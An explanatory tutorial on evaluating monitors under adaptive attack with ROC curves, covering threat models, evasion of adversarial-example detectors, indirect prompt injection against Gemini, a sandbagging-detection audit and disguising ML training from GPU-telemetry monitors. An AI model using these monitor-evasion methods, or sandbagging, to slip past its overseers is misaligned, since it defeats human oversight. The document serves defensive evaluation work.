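# Evaluating a classifier under adaptive attack: how to read its ROC curve

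## ROC curves, monitors and attackers who know the rule

A monitor, such as a spam filter, fraud detector or malware scanner, is a classifier that checks a stream of cases and flags the ones it rates as harmful. People usually test a monitor by running it on cases already known to be harmful or harmless and counting its mistakes. The standard way to display those mistakes is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The usual reading of the curve assumes that harmful cases stay the same whatever rule the monitor applies. But spammers and fraudsters learn what gets through and send more of it, so an ROC curve for a monitor facing them has to come from a different kind of test.

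### From scores to a curve

Most monitors give each case a numerical score and then decide whether to flag it. A higher score normally means that the monitor rates the case as more likely to be harmful. The decision rule determines which scores are flagged. It includes the threshold, which is the score at which flagging starts, and the direction, which is usually to flag high scores.

A harmful case is one the monitor should flag, and a harmless case is one it should not. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so an operator who wants to catch more harm must accept more false alarms.

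The ROC curve plots TPR (vertical axis) against FPR (horizontal axis) for every possible threshold. Howard, Qi and Silva (2026), in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, a set of tutorials for mathematicians, draw it by lowering the threshold from the highest score to the lowest. The curve runs from (0, 0), where the monitor flags nothing, to (1, 1), where it flags everything. At one threshold in between, the monitor in their example catches 31% of the positives at an FPR of 5.4%. Particle physicists often plot TPR against the share of negatives correctly left unflagged instead, and many machine-learning papers plot 1/FPR, which spreads out the differences between very good classifiers.

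A monitor that flagged 30% of cases at random would flag 30% of the harmful ones and 30% of the harmless ones. Random flagging therefore gives points on the line TPR = FPR, called the diagonal. The further a curve rises above the diagonal, the better the monitor's discrimination, its ability to separate harmful from harmless cases. A curve can also fall below the diagonal, and swapping flag for no-flag does not fix this against an attacker who adapts.

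The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the ROC curve in one number, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn harmful case scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one, with ties counting half. The reason is easiest to see when there are no ties. If the threshold is set at one harmless case's score, the TPR is the share of harmful cases that score higher. Repeating this for every harmless case moves along the horizontal axis in equal steps, so the average of those TPRs is the area under the curve.

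### A running example

One invented monitor will serve as the example from here on. Its scores for harmless cases follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its scores for harmful cases follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. It flags every case that scores at or above a threshold t. Writing Φ(z) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z,

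FPR = 1 − Φ(t) and TPR = 1 − Φ(t − 2).

At a threshold of 1.645, the FPR is 5% and the TPR is 64%. The monitor flags about 640 of every 1,000 harmful cases and misses about 360, and it also flags about 50 of every 1,000 harmless cases.

| Threshold | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 3.090 | 0.1% | 14% |
| 2.326 | 1% | 37% |
| 1.645 | 5% | 64% |
| 1.282 | 10% | 76% |
| 0 | 50% | 98% |

Eliminating t from the two equations gives the curve TPR = Φ(2 + Φ⁻¹(FPR)). This is a case of the binormal model, which *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) describes as by far the most frequently used parametric model for ROC curves. Because the two score distributions differ only in location, the curve is concave and stays above the diagonal.

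Under the ranking definition, the AUC is the probability that a random harmful score exceeds a random harmless one. The harmful score minus the harmless score is normal with mean 2 and variance 1 + 1 = 2, so it is positive with probability Φ(2/√2) = Φ(1.414) = 0.921. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) derives the same formula for any two normal score distributions.

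An AUC of 0.921 does not show how well the monitor performs at the threshold an operator will use, as Howard and colleagues also point out. A second monitor, whose harmful scores have mean 3.16 and standard deviation 2, with harmless scores distributed as before, also has an AUC of 0.921. At an FPR of 1% it catches 66% of harmful cases, against 37% for the example monitor. At an FPR of 50% it does slightly worse, catching 94% against 98%. An operator who can tolerate few false alarms should clearly prefer the second monitor, but could not tell this from the AUC.

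### The assumption about harmful cases

TPR and FPR are each shares within one class, so they do not depend on how common harmful cases are. The example monitor at threshold 1.645 flags 64% of the harmful cases and 5% of the harmless ones, whether one case in ten is harmful or one in ten thousand. This made ROC curves attractive to people who cannot predict how common harmful cases will be. But the rates can change if the mix of cases within either class changes.

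Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, warned that an old curve need not predict new performance if a class contains subclasses whose frequencies vary at different rates. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, answered that many domains don't have this problem. In an epidemic more people carry the infection, but "barring a mutation of the organism" the infected show the same symptoms in the same proportions, so a diagnostic test keeps its TPR. Fawcett and Flach granted that mobile-phone fraud is a harder case, because there are several kinds of fraudster and the mix can change.

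The shifts in that exchange have causes outside the classifier, but an attacker produces a shift that depends on the classifier. Ordinary ROC analysis treats the distribution of harmful scores, p(score | harmful), as fixed, so testers can sample it once. With an attacker, the distribution becomes p(score | harmful, rule), which changes whenever the rule does. In the epidemic comparison, the organism would mutate every time a laboratory changed its test, always in a way that defeated the new test.

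*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; first published in a journal in 2014) points out that cross-validation and bootstrapping, the usual ways of estimating a classifier's performance, assume that data in operation will follow the same distribution as the data its designers collected while building it. If an attacker changes that distribution, resampling the collected data more times only narrows the error bars around an estimate for the wrong population.

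Biggio and colleagues give the example of a login system that combines a fingerprint score with a face score, using data from 517 users. At a setting that accepted 90% of genuine users, the system let through 0.1% of impostors. They then simulated a perfect fake of one trait by giving each impostor the genuine user's own score for it. The system let in 10% of impostors with a fake face and about 70% with a fake fingerprint. If impostors count as the harmful cases, the TPR fell from 99.9% to 90% with the fake face and to about 30% with the fake fingerprint. The FPR stayed at 10% throughout, because genuine users had done nothing differently. Biggio and colleagues concede that assuming perfect fakes may be too pessimistic, so the 70% is best read as what happens if forgers get very good.

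### Describing the attacker

A TPR under attack means little without a description of the attacker, which security researchers call a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing image classifiers and similar systems, argues that without one a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute. An attacker with no limits, for example, could alter the classifier's weights, the numbers it uses to compute its scores. For a monitor, the threat model must specify what the attacker knows, what they may change, what the change must leave intact, how often they may retry, and who moves last.

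Biggio and colleagues described attackers by their goal, knowledge and capability, and used these to derive a rational attacker's best strategy. Carlini and colleagues use the same three headings, and the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, still uses much the same ones.

Biggio and colleagues' first worked example is spam filtering, where the spammer wants to get the largest possible share of spam past the filter. Other attackers might care about one particular message, or might want the filter to block legitimate mail, and those goals would call for different tests.

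Attackers differ in how much they know about the monitor. Some see only whether it flagged an attempt, while others see scores, know the threshold or hold the model's weights. Biggio and colleagues ask the tester to state what the attacker knows about the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the fitted parameters and any feedback from the classifier. The spammer in their example knows which words the filter counts, how much weight each word carries and where the threshold lies. An attacker who knows all this gains nothing more from the training data or from feedback.

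The spammer may insert words that are common in legitimate mail and disguise words that are typical of spam, up to a maximum number of words per email. The spammer cannot change legitimate mail or the filter's training data. The tester needs to state the restriction on training data, because some attackers can poison it. In Biggio and colleagues' network-intrusion example, the detector setting that looked slightly better without an attack became the worse choice once attack samples made up about 1% of the training data. The attack set is all the changes that a tester allows the attacker to make to a harmful case, including no change.

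The changed case must still serve the attacker's purpose. A malicious program that evades a scanner by no longer doing anything malicious is useless to its author. Much research on image classifiers approximates this requirement by allowing only small changes to each picture, but Carlini and colleagues note that the size of the change may not matter for malware, where the real requirement is that the program still works. The word limit in the spam example is a similar proxy, since it limits the number of edits but doesn't guarantee that the email still sells anything.

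With these choices made, the best attack is easy to compute. The filter's score is a weighted sum over the words present, so the spammer ranks words by the size of their weights and works down the list, inserting those that lower the score and disguising those that raise it, until reaching the limit. The ranking doesn't depend on the threshold. This procedure is exactly optimal for a simple sum, but nobody can compute the best attack exactly for most modern classifiers.

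Biggio and colleagues took 20,000 emails from a public collection, trained on the earlier 10,000 and tested on the later 10,000. They compared eight filters, built with two learning methods and four vocabulary sizes, and measured the area under the part of the ROC curve where the FPR is at most 10%. Without an attack, the eight filters performed almost equally well. Under attack, their performance fell at very different rates, and each filter's area reached zero once the spammer could change somewhere between 30 and 50 words. At that point, no threshold with an FPR of 10% or less caught any spam. A logistic regression filter with 20,000 words withstood the attack best, although its results without an attack did not set it apart. The exact word counts deserve some caution because the simulated attack edited lists of word occurrences and did not produce readable emails.

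An attacker may send probes to learn how the monitor behaves, and may also retry the harmful request itself. Retrying can be enough even if the attacker learns nothing about the rule. At threshold 1.645 the running example misses 36% of harmful cases, so an attacker who can submit five versions with independent scores gets at least one through 89% of the time. A threat model should therefore specify a limit on attempts and the consequences of a flag, since losing an account after the first flag is very different from receiving an error message.

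### Why testers assume that the attacker knows the rule

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. One, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should remain secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system".

Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to classifiers, arguing that a defender cannot reasonably count on the method staying secret, even when the attacker has no direct access to the model. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, a study of people who game classifiers, give practical reasons: details leak, outsiders can often work out a rule by observing its decisions, and in some fields regulation requires disclosure.

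An attacker who knows everything can do whatever a less informed attacker can, so a monitor that withstands every attack available to the fully informed attacker also withstands the less informed one, but the reverse does not hold. This argument applies to the best attack available to each attacker. A clumsy attack that uses full knowledge may well do worse than a patient one that uses only flag outcomes.

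Defenders may keep some secrets, as cryptographers keep keys, but Carlini and colleagues set two conditions. The secret must be easy to replace if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to extract it by querying the system. New randomness for every case meets these conditions if the tester treats its distribution as public. A fixed random quantity added to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can work it out by comparing observed outputs with expected ones.

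A monitor's threshold is a poor secret by this standard. The operator cannot change it at will, because it largely depends on how many false alarms the operator can tolerate. An attacker who sees flag outcomes and can make a case slightly milder or stronger can also find the threshold by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in, and ten probes narrow that range about a thousandfold. Operators may still prefer not to publish their thresholds, and Hardt and colleagues allow that some classifiers may perform well only when kept secret. But an operator who relies on secrecy should say so, and should expect the measured performance to hold only while the threshold remains secret.

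### Classification as a game

The remaining part of the threat model is the order in which the attacker and defender move. In spam filtering, spammers find a way past the filter, designers collect the new messages and retrain it, and the spammers start again. Biggio and colleagues call this a reactive arms race and recommend that designers simulate the next attack before deployment. But the filter stays fixed between updates while spammers work on it, so the attacker moves last against each version.

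Hardt and colleagues modeled this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the other responds. The field that studies such games, strategic classification, takes its name from the title of their paper. The first player, Jury, publishes a classifier. The second, Contestant, sees it and may then alter an input, incurring a penalty for doing so. Jury wants the classifier's decision on the altered input to match the true label of the original.

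Contestant gets +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so it gains 2 by turning a rejection into an acceptance. It therefore alters a rejected input exactly when the cheapest change that would get it accepted costs less than 2. Hardt and colleagues open with the example of a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their parents' home, which predicts success quite well until parents start buying books that nobody reads. Suppose that each extra book costs 0.04 on this scale. Parents then gain by buying up to 49 books to reach the cut-off, so a cut-off of 100 in effect admits every household that began with 51 or more. A school that anticipates this can publish a cut-off of 149 and admit the households that began with at least 100.

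The school's correction works because deserving families buy books too. Operators of monitors usually cannot rely on honest users to adapt in the same way. For example, most honest customers do not know a bank's fraud threshold and do not adjust their payments to it, so when the bank tightens its rule to catch disguised fraud, some of their payments become false positives. Harmful cases depend on the rule in both settings, but the correction is much less complete for monitors.

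Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods for learning a nearly optimal classifier when the cost function has a simple structure, in which each state has a cost that doesn't depend on how one reaches it. For general cost functions, they proved that even approximating the optimum is computationally intractable under standard assumptions. They also tested their approach on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where it outperformed a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and the estimate of the spammers' costs was partly wrong.

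*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) points out that the model assumes people know the classifier perfectly and can compute their best response to it. That is doubtful for ordinary loan applicants, and in some later models people instead copy what worked for others. In a security test, the assumption matches Kerckhoffs's and errs on the safe side, since real attackers may know less.

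Classical strategic classification also assumes that the true label stays fixed while the features change, but recent work relaxes this assumption. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) studies people whose response to a classifier can improve the outcome it predicts, and *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models responses that change people's labels. Anyone who tests a monitor also has to check, case by case, whether an attacker's change alters the true label or only the features. Hardt and colleagues mention spammers who could make their messages look more innocent by removing a link to malware. Without the link, the message no longer serves its purpose, and a tester who scored it as a missed harmful case would understate the monitor's performance.

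## Fixed-attack benchmarks and adaptive tests

Once testers have a threat model, they can run existing attacks or build new ones for the monitor under test. A fixed attack is one they choose without regard to that monitor, while an adaptive attack is one they design against it after its builders have fully specified it. Some monitors catch nearly every fixed attack but almost no adaptive ones, so readers need to know which kind of attack produced a ROC curve to interpret it.

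### The two procedures

In a fixed benchmark, every monitor faces the same stored attacks:

1. The organizers collect harmful cases, including disguised ones, and a sample of harmless cases.
2. They store the collection and stop changing it.
3. They run each monitor on the whole collection and record its scores.
4. They draw a ROC curve for each monitor and compare the curves.

An adaptive test starts from one particular monitor:

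1. The testers state the threat model, including the attack set.
2. The builders freeze the monitor, which means its weights, any processing of the input, the decision rule and the distribution of any randomness.
3. The attackers study the frozen monitor, work out why existing attacks might fail against it, and design attacks that should succeed.
4. They run these attacks, look at what the monitor still catches, and revise the attacks until they run out of ideas or budget.
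5. The testers score the attacked harmful cases and the harmless cases, and draw the ROC curve.
6. If anyone changes the monitor afterwards, the result lapses and the test starts again from step 2.

Builders have to freeze the monitor before the attacks begin because the attacker moves last in real use. If they patch it after seeing the attacks and then report its performance on those same attacks, they reverse that order. Even a small repair counts as a change, since it may only move the weakness somewhere else. Attackers, in turn, have to stay within the stated threat model. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack outside it may teach people something useful but does not refute the builders' claim.

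Suppose a benchmark's stored attacks lower the harmful scores in the running example by 0.5 on average without changing their spread. At threshold 1.645, the TPR falls from 64% to 44% and the FPR stays at 5%. The 44% is a sound estimate for attackers who send those attacks, but it is not a lower bound on the TPR. An attacker who studies this monitor may find changes that lower its scores by 1 or by 3, and the benchmark doesn't measure how far such an attacker could lower them.

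An attack is fixed or adaptive only in relation to a particular monitor, so a stored set of attacks can be adaptive against one monitor and fixed against another. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from Google DeepMind, using instructions that an attacker hides in an email or calendar entry for an AI assistant to read and obey. The assistant itself had to resist, with no separate monitor, but the same reasoning applies. A set of 1,799 prompts, with attacks optimized against Gemini 2.0, succeeded 92% of the time on that model but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist such attacks. Shi and colleagues then optimized new attacks against Gemini 2.5, and the best of their three methods succeeded 54% of the time in an email scenario and 95% in a calendar scenario. These scenarios differ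 from the ones in the stored set, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. Still, Shi and colleagues concluded that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had used only the stored set.

### What fixed benchmarks are good for

A fixed benchmark makes monitors easy to compare. All monitors face the same cases, so differences in their scores cannot come from differences in attacker skill. In an adaptive test, a monitor may look good because the team that attacked it was slow or inexperienced. However, the ranking from a fixed benchmark holds only for the stored attacks.

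Stored attacks also suit regression testing, which checks that an update has not broken something that used to work. Running a stored set takes little effort, while a full adaptive test may take weeks of skilled work. A sensible routine is to add the successful attacks from every adaptive test to the stored set and run that set after each update. If the monitor misses an old attack, its builders can fix that weakness before they commission new attacks.

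A fixed attack can expose a weak monitor with little effort. Shi and colleagues tried several defenses, including a filter that flags text when a language model rates it as improbable. They set its threshold to give an FPR of 1%. Attacks built without regard to the filter still succeeded more than 90% of the time with the best method, which was enough to reject the filter without an adaptive attack. The filter was suited to strings of random characters, but two of the three attack methods wrote ordinary sentences.

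Fixed attacks also provide a baseline for adaptive ones. Shi and colleagues ran three attack methods against eight defenses, with the defense in place during the search (adaptive) and without it (fixed). The adaptive version did at least as well as the fixed one in 16 of the 24 combinations and worse in the other eight. An attacker who knows about a defense can always reuse an attack that ignores it, so those eight results show that the adaptive search failed to find the best available attack. Shi and colleagues suspect that the defended model gave the search poor feedback. Testers should therefore run both kinds and keep whichever attack does more damage, to help check that the attack was strong enough.

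A monitor that fails a fixed benchmark is weak, but passing is little evidence of robustness. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to non-adaptive attacks necessary but not sufficient, and consider a test that uses only such attacks to be of very limited use. They reason that people developed and tuned existing attacks against existing defenses, so these attacks may work badly or fail against a new defense for reasons unrelated to its security.

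### Ten detectors in 2017

Most of the evidence for this view comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered, usually slightly, so that a classifier mislabels them. By 2017, attempts to build classifiers that label altered images correctly had mostly failed, and several groups were trying to detect the images instead. Such a detector is a monitor whose harmful cases are altered images and whose harmless cases are natural ones.

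In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers against three attackers. The first attacker did not know that a detector existed. The second knew everything about the detector, including its parameters. The third knew its design and training method but had to develop the attack on a substitute detector trained on different data.

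To model an attacker unaware of the detector, Carlini and Wagner used a strong general-purpose attack instead of the quick, simple ones that many builders had used. Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than people had believed. One detector, which reads a classifier's internal activity, caught 99% of images from simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train had a TPR of 81% at an FPR of 28%. The stronger attack was still a fixed attack, since it took no account of the detector.

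Carlini and Wagner then tailored an attack to each detector. To attack an image classifier, the attacker usually writes down an objective, a number that falls as the attack gets closer to success, and a computer adjusts the picture step by step to reduce it. Carlini and Wagner wrote objectives that were low only when the picture fooled both the classifier and the detector. All ten detectors failed. Five made the classifier no harder to attack, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple images. "Harder" means that the attacker had to change the picture more, because with enough change the attacks nearly always succeeded.

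A detector can pass a fixed test by relying on a quirk of the dataset. One detector used a statistical summary of the pixels to separate altered images from natural ones on a standard dataset of handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the images' borders, which are almost always blank in that dataset, while standard attacks leave faint marks there. An attacker who knows this can leave the borders alone. On a dataset of color photographs, where borders are not blank, the difference disappeared even without an adaptive attacker.

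A fixed-attack score can also favor the detector that is easier to beat with a tailored attack, as happened with two detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested. They retrained one classifier to put altered images in a class of their own, and it caught 98.5% of the general-purpose attacks on the digits. The other detector, which runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flags images on which the answers vary, caught only 75%. Under tailored attack, the average change that the attacker needed rose from 2.05 on an unprotected network to 2.26 for the retrained classifier and 3.68 for the randomized detector, where the change was large enough for people to start noticing it.

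Carlini and Wagner's first attack tailored to the randomized detector failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. They found that the attack's objective gave the search almost no guidance, rewrote it, and reached a success rate of 98%. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported that the detector largely passed an adaptive test.

The 2017 paper recommended reporting TPR and FPR separately, not just accuracy. It suggested giving at least the TPR at an FPR of 1%, and preferably the whole ROC curve. It also proposed testing against an attacker unaware of the defense, but only as a first step. Carlini and colleagues later regretted that the paper had not made this explicit, since other researchers had cited it to justify testing against such an attacker alone.

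### Thirteen defenses in 2020

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that the share of new defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They examined thirteen defenses from leading machine-learning conferences, almost all of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks. Their own attacks pushed the performance of every one well below what its builders had reported. Twelve of the thirteen teams replied and confirmed the results.

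The attacks that defense builders called adaptive were often weak. Many builders reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without asking what needed to change for their own. Others used objectives that did not match the attacker's goal. Some searches were too short or did not account for randomness in the defense. Tramèr and colleagues did better with well-known tools, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the builders' own.

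The most instructive of these faults is a mismatched objective, where the attack optimizes for something other than evading the detector. One detector adds random noise to an image and checks how much the classifier's scores move, assuming that altered images are less stable than natural ones. Its builders reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues split the detector's score into two parts. One part is high when noise often changes the label, and the other is high when the classifier is unusually confident about the original image. Common attacks lower one part but raise the other. An attack that makes the smallest possible change produces an unstable image, while one that pushes the scores as far as it can toward the wrong label makes the classifier overconfident. Tramèr and colleagues instead took an ordinary image from another class and altered the attacked image until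 the classifier's scores for the two matched. The detection rate fell to 17%. When they also averaged over the noise during the search, it fell to 0%, so the detector flagged harmless images more often than attacked ones.

Tramèr and colleagues expected another defense to hold, since its builders seemed to have done everything right. It had one detector per class, and only the predicted class's detector could reject an image. The builders' attack tried to raise the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors at once, which used up much of the permitted change to the image on detectors that did not matter. Tramèr and colleagues instead attacked one wrong class's detector at a time and kept the best result over all the classes. At an FPR of 5%, this lowered the defense's accuracy under attack from 30% to 11%, and that of a second version from 55% to 37%. Longer searches and more restarts lowered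 these figures by only about one more percentage point, so some of the protection appears to have been real.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that, for any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it. Testing a new monitor against a library of old attacks therefore can't prove it robust, even if every attack was adaptive when written. They recommend using such a library only as a sanity check.

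They also argue that no automated tool can replace attacks that people design for the defense at hand. A leading automated suite had tested four of the same defenses and only partly broke two that their own attacks broke completely. But Shi and colleagues found that attacks written by hand could not keep pace with new versions of Gemini, so they automated the search and reran it on each version. Rerunning a search is much better than replaying its old results, as the jump from 18% showed. But the eight combinations in which the search did worse than a fixed attack show the limits of keeping the same search method while the defense changes. A practical compromise is to rerun automated searches after every update and have people design attacks before any release that relies on the monitor.

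### Five rounds of hiding AI training

Large drops under adaptation also occur outside image classification. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) reports results for an audit that detects sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. The audit's AUC fell from 0.978 to 0.560 after two rounds of adaptation.

Several proposals for governing AI would limit or register large training runs, which requires a way to tell whether a chip is training a model. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier to detect training from nine readings that graphics processors (GPUs) already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Training counts as the harmful case. Their data came from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Of these, 867 were training runs,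 and 421 of those were disguised. They assumed throughout that nobody could tamper with the readings.

Rahman and Tajdari's headline result is an accuracy of 98.2%, with a TPR of 98.9% and an FPR of 3.1%. They used cross-validation and kept all the data from any one run on the same side of the split, but other runs with the same disguise could still be in the training data. The 98.2% therefore measures accuracy on disguises that were mostly also in the training data, along with a large number of undisguised runs.

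They also ran five rounds between an evader and a monitor. In each round they designed new disguises to exploit weaknesses in the current classifier, measured how many disguised runs it still caught, and retrained it on the new examples. The 20 families of disguises included changing how heavily a workload used the chip, imitating permitted work, and mixing training with other tasks. In the fifth round the evader had access to the classifier's internals.

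| Round | Previous classifier, new disguises | Retrained, disguise included | Retrained, disguise left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 100% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | 83–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | 71–100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5, internals known | 6–100% | 100% | 43–87% |

The entries are detection rates, and each range covers the different disguises in that round. The first column of results comes closest to an adaptive test, since the evader was trying to beat a particular classifier. The middle column is a regression test, and its perfect scores show only that retraining fixed the known weaknesses.

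For the last column, Rahman and Tajdari left one family out of the training data and tested on it. Detection averaged 95.2% over the 18 families that did not use the classifier's internals, and 92.2% over all 20. These averages measure generalization, meaning whether the classifier has learned something that disguised training runs have in common or has only memorized each disguise. They give a reasonable idea of how the monitor would do against somebody who invents a new disguise without studying it.

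The held-out test does not show what happens when the attacker responds to the final classifier. The evader designed each family against an earlier classifier, so a family that returns as a held-out test is a fixed attack. The held-out figures also come from many classifiers, each trained without one family, and a regulator would deploy none of them. The averages give every family equal weight, whereas an attacker would choose the family that works best. Detection was 59% for the hardest family that did not use the internals, and 43% for the hardest overall.

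In rounds 4 and 5, the held-out results did not predict how far detection would fall under adaptive attack. With families held out, the round-4 method caught 98–100% of disguised runs on a single GPU. Once the evader could examine the round-4 classifier, the most successful disguise cut detection to 6%.

Rahman and Tajdari retrained the classifier again, and it caught every disguise it had been trained on. Nobody designed a new attack against this version, so its performance against an adaptive attacker is unknown. They call for more rounds in which the evader knows the classifier's internals, to find out whether the classifier becomes more resistant over time or such an evader can always avoid detection, and how much computing the evader must give up.

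Rahman and Tajdari expect the defender to have the advantage. For the same amount of data, training a model takes about three times as much computation as running it, and an evader can spread out that energy use but not eliminate it. This makes it plausible that hiding a large training run is slow and expensive. The rising held-out figures in rounds 1 to 4 are consistent with this, especially for training spread over several GPUs, which matters most to regulators. But the round-5 figures are too low to settle the question. Rahman and Tajdari describe round 5 as a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator. However, they have released their classifier to the public, so an evader would ordinarily know the internals of that version if someone deployed it.

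### Attacking each detector through its own score

One way to compare monitors fairly in an adaptive test, where each monitor faces its own attacks, is to keep the other test conditions the same. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) used the same datasets and the same limit on changes for every image detector, but optimized a separate attack against each detector's own score. No color value in a picture could change by more than 8/255 of its full range.

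Vashagh and Razavi-Far's own detector uses two networks. A fixed classifier names the object in the picture, and a separate verifier assigns a probability to that answer. The lower this probability, the higher the suspicion score. They trained the verifier on altered pictures that they had optimized to fool both networks. They compared the detector with four established ones that compute a score from the classifier's confidence or internal activity.

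| Image collection | Verifier, AUC | Four other detectors, AUC | Verifier, TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 0.79 | 0.01–0.03 | 39% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.81 | 0.07–0.16 | 42% |
| STL-10 (objects) | 0.80 | 0.01–0.37 | 47% |

The four older detectors did far worse than guessing, because the attacks made altered pictures look less suspicious than natural ones. At an FPR of 5%, none caught more than 2.4% of the attacks. The verifier did clearly better, but it still missed more than half of the attacks at that FPR. Its advantage came almost entirely from training on attacks aimed at its own score. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed that part of the training in an experiment on CIFAR-10, its AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.01.

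Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tried two search methods that they had not used in training, and the AUC moved by less than half a percentage point. This is some evidence that the verifier had not just learned the quirks of one search method, but all three methods searched for attacks within the same limit. When they limited the total change to the picture instead of the change to each color value, the TPR at an FPR of 5% fell to 3% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on SVHN, although it rose to 62% on STL-10. Part of the fall may be due to a looser limit. On the small pictures in CIFAR-10 and SVHN, changing every value by the full 8/255 gives a total change of 1.74 on the scale they used, and the new limit was 3.0. Whatever the cause, the AUC of about 0.8 applies only to the attack set on which they measured it.

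Even within that attack set, 0.8 may be too high for some attackers. Each attack had to make the classifier give one wrong answer chosen in advance. An attacker who would accept any wrong answer could try them all and keep the picture with the lowest suspicion score, as Tramèr and colleagues did against the defense with one detector per class.

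## Computing the ROC curve under attack

An adaptive test produces several altered versions of each harmful case. For each case, testers take the lowest score among the versions that still achieve its harmful purpose. They then draw the ROC curve by comparing these scores with the scores of ordinary harmless cases.

### The algorithm

Testers start with a frozen monitor, a threat model, a sample of harmful cases and a sample of harmless ones.

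1. For each harmful case, run every attack and save the altered versions. Add the unaltered case to the list.
2. Discard any version that no longer serves the attacker's purpose.
3. Score the remaining versions and keep the lowest score.
4. Score the harmless cases as they are.
5. For each threshold t, take the TPR as the share of harmful cases whose lowest score is at least t, and the FPR as the share of harmless cases that score at least t. Plot one against the other.

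Including the unaltered case in the list keeps every harmful case in the sample, even when all the altered versions fail the check in step 2. If that check is slow, for example because a person has to read every message, testers can score the versions first, then check them from the lowest score up and stop at the first one that works.

The attacks in step 1 must target the monitor's own score. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) tested detectors of images unlike those a classifier was trained on. One detector had an AUC of 0.813 under attacks on the classifier's label, but only 0.544 under attacks on its detection score.

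Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein used essentially this algorithm on the same kind of detector in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020). They attacked only the unfamiliar images, up to 1,000 from each collection, with five restarts of a 500-step search. They also tried attacks that had worked on other models, and kept the worst result for each image. Two of their detectors had similar AUCs without an attack, 0.924 and 0.907, but under attack the first fell to 0.110 and the second to 0.745.

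An attack can create many ties by pushing harmful scores down to a floor, such as zero, where many harmless scores already lie. The usual AUC gives half credit for a tie, so a monitor that gives every case the same score gets 0.5. Bitterwolf and colleagues define a conservative AUC that gives no credit for ties. The two measures agreed in all of the paper's reported results, but where they differ, the conservative AUC is safer to report.

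### Why the minimum is taken case by case

In this invented example, three attacks run on five harmful cases, and the monitor flags scores of 1.645 or more.

| Case | Unaltered | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.9 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| B | 2.4 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| C | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| D | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| E | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
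| TPR | 100% | 60% | 80% | 80% | 20% |

The TPR averages 73% over the three attacks and is 60% under the best single attack. But an attacker who knows the monitor can score all the versions of a case privately and send the one that works, so four of the five cases evade detection and the TPR is 20%. Averaging each case's scores over the three attacks would overstate the TPR even more, at 100%, because all five averages are above the threshold.

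*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) recommends this case-by-case approach of running many attacks and taking the best one for each case before averaging over cases. Carlini and colleagues note that the best single attack often comes close to the case-by-case result in practice. They still prefer the case-by-case approach, partly because it avoids unhelpful findings such as "A is more robust against attack X, and B against attack Y".

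### One attack for every threshold

The algorithm computes each case's minimum score once and uses it at every threshold. For a rule that flags a case when its score is at least t, this gives the same result as optimizing the attack separately for each threshold.

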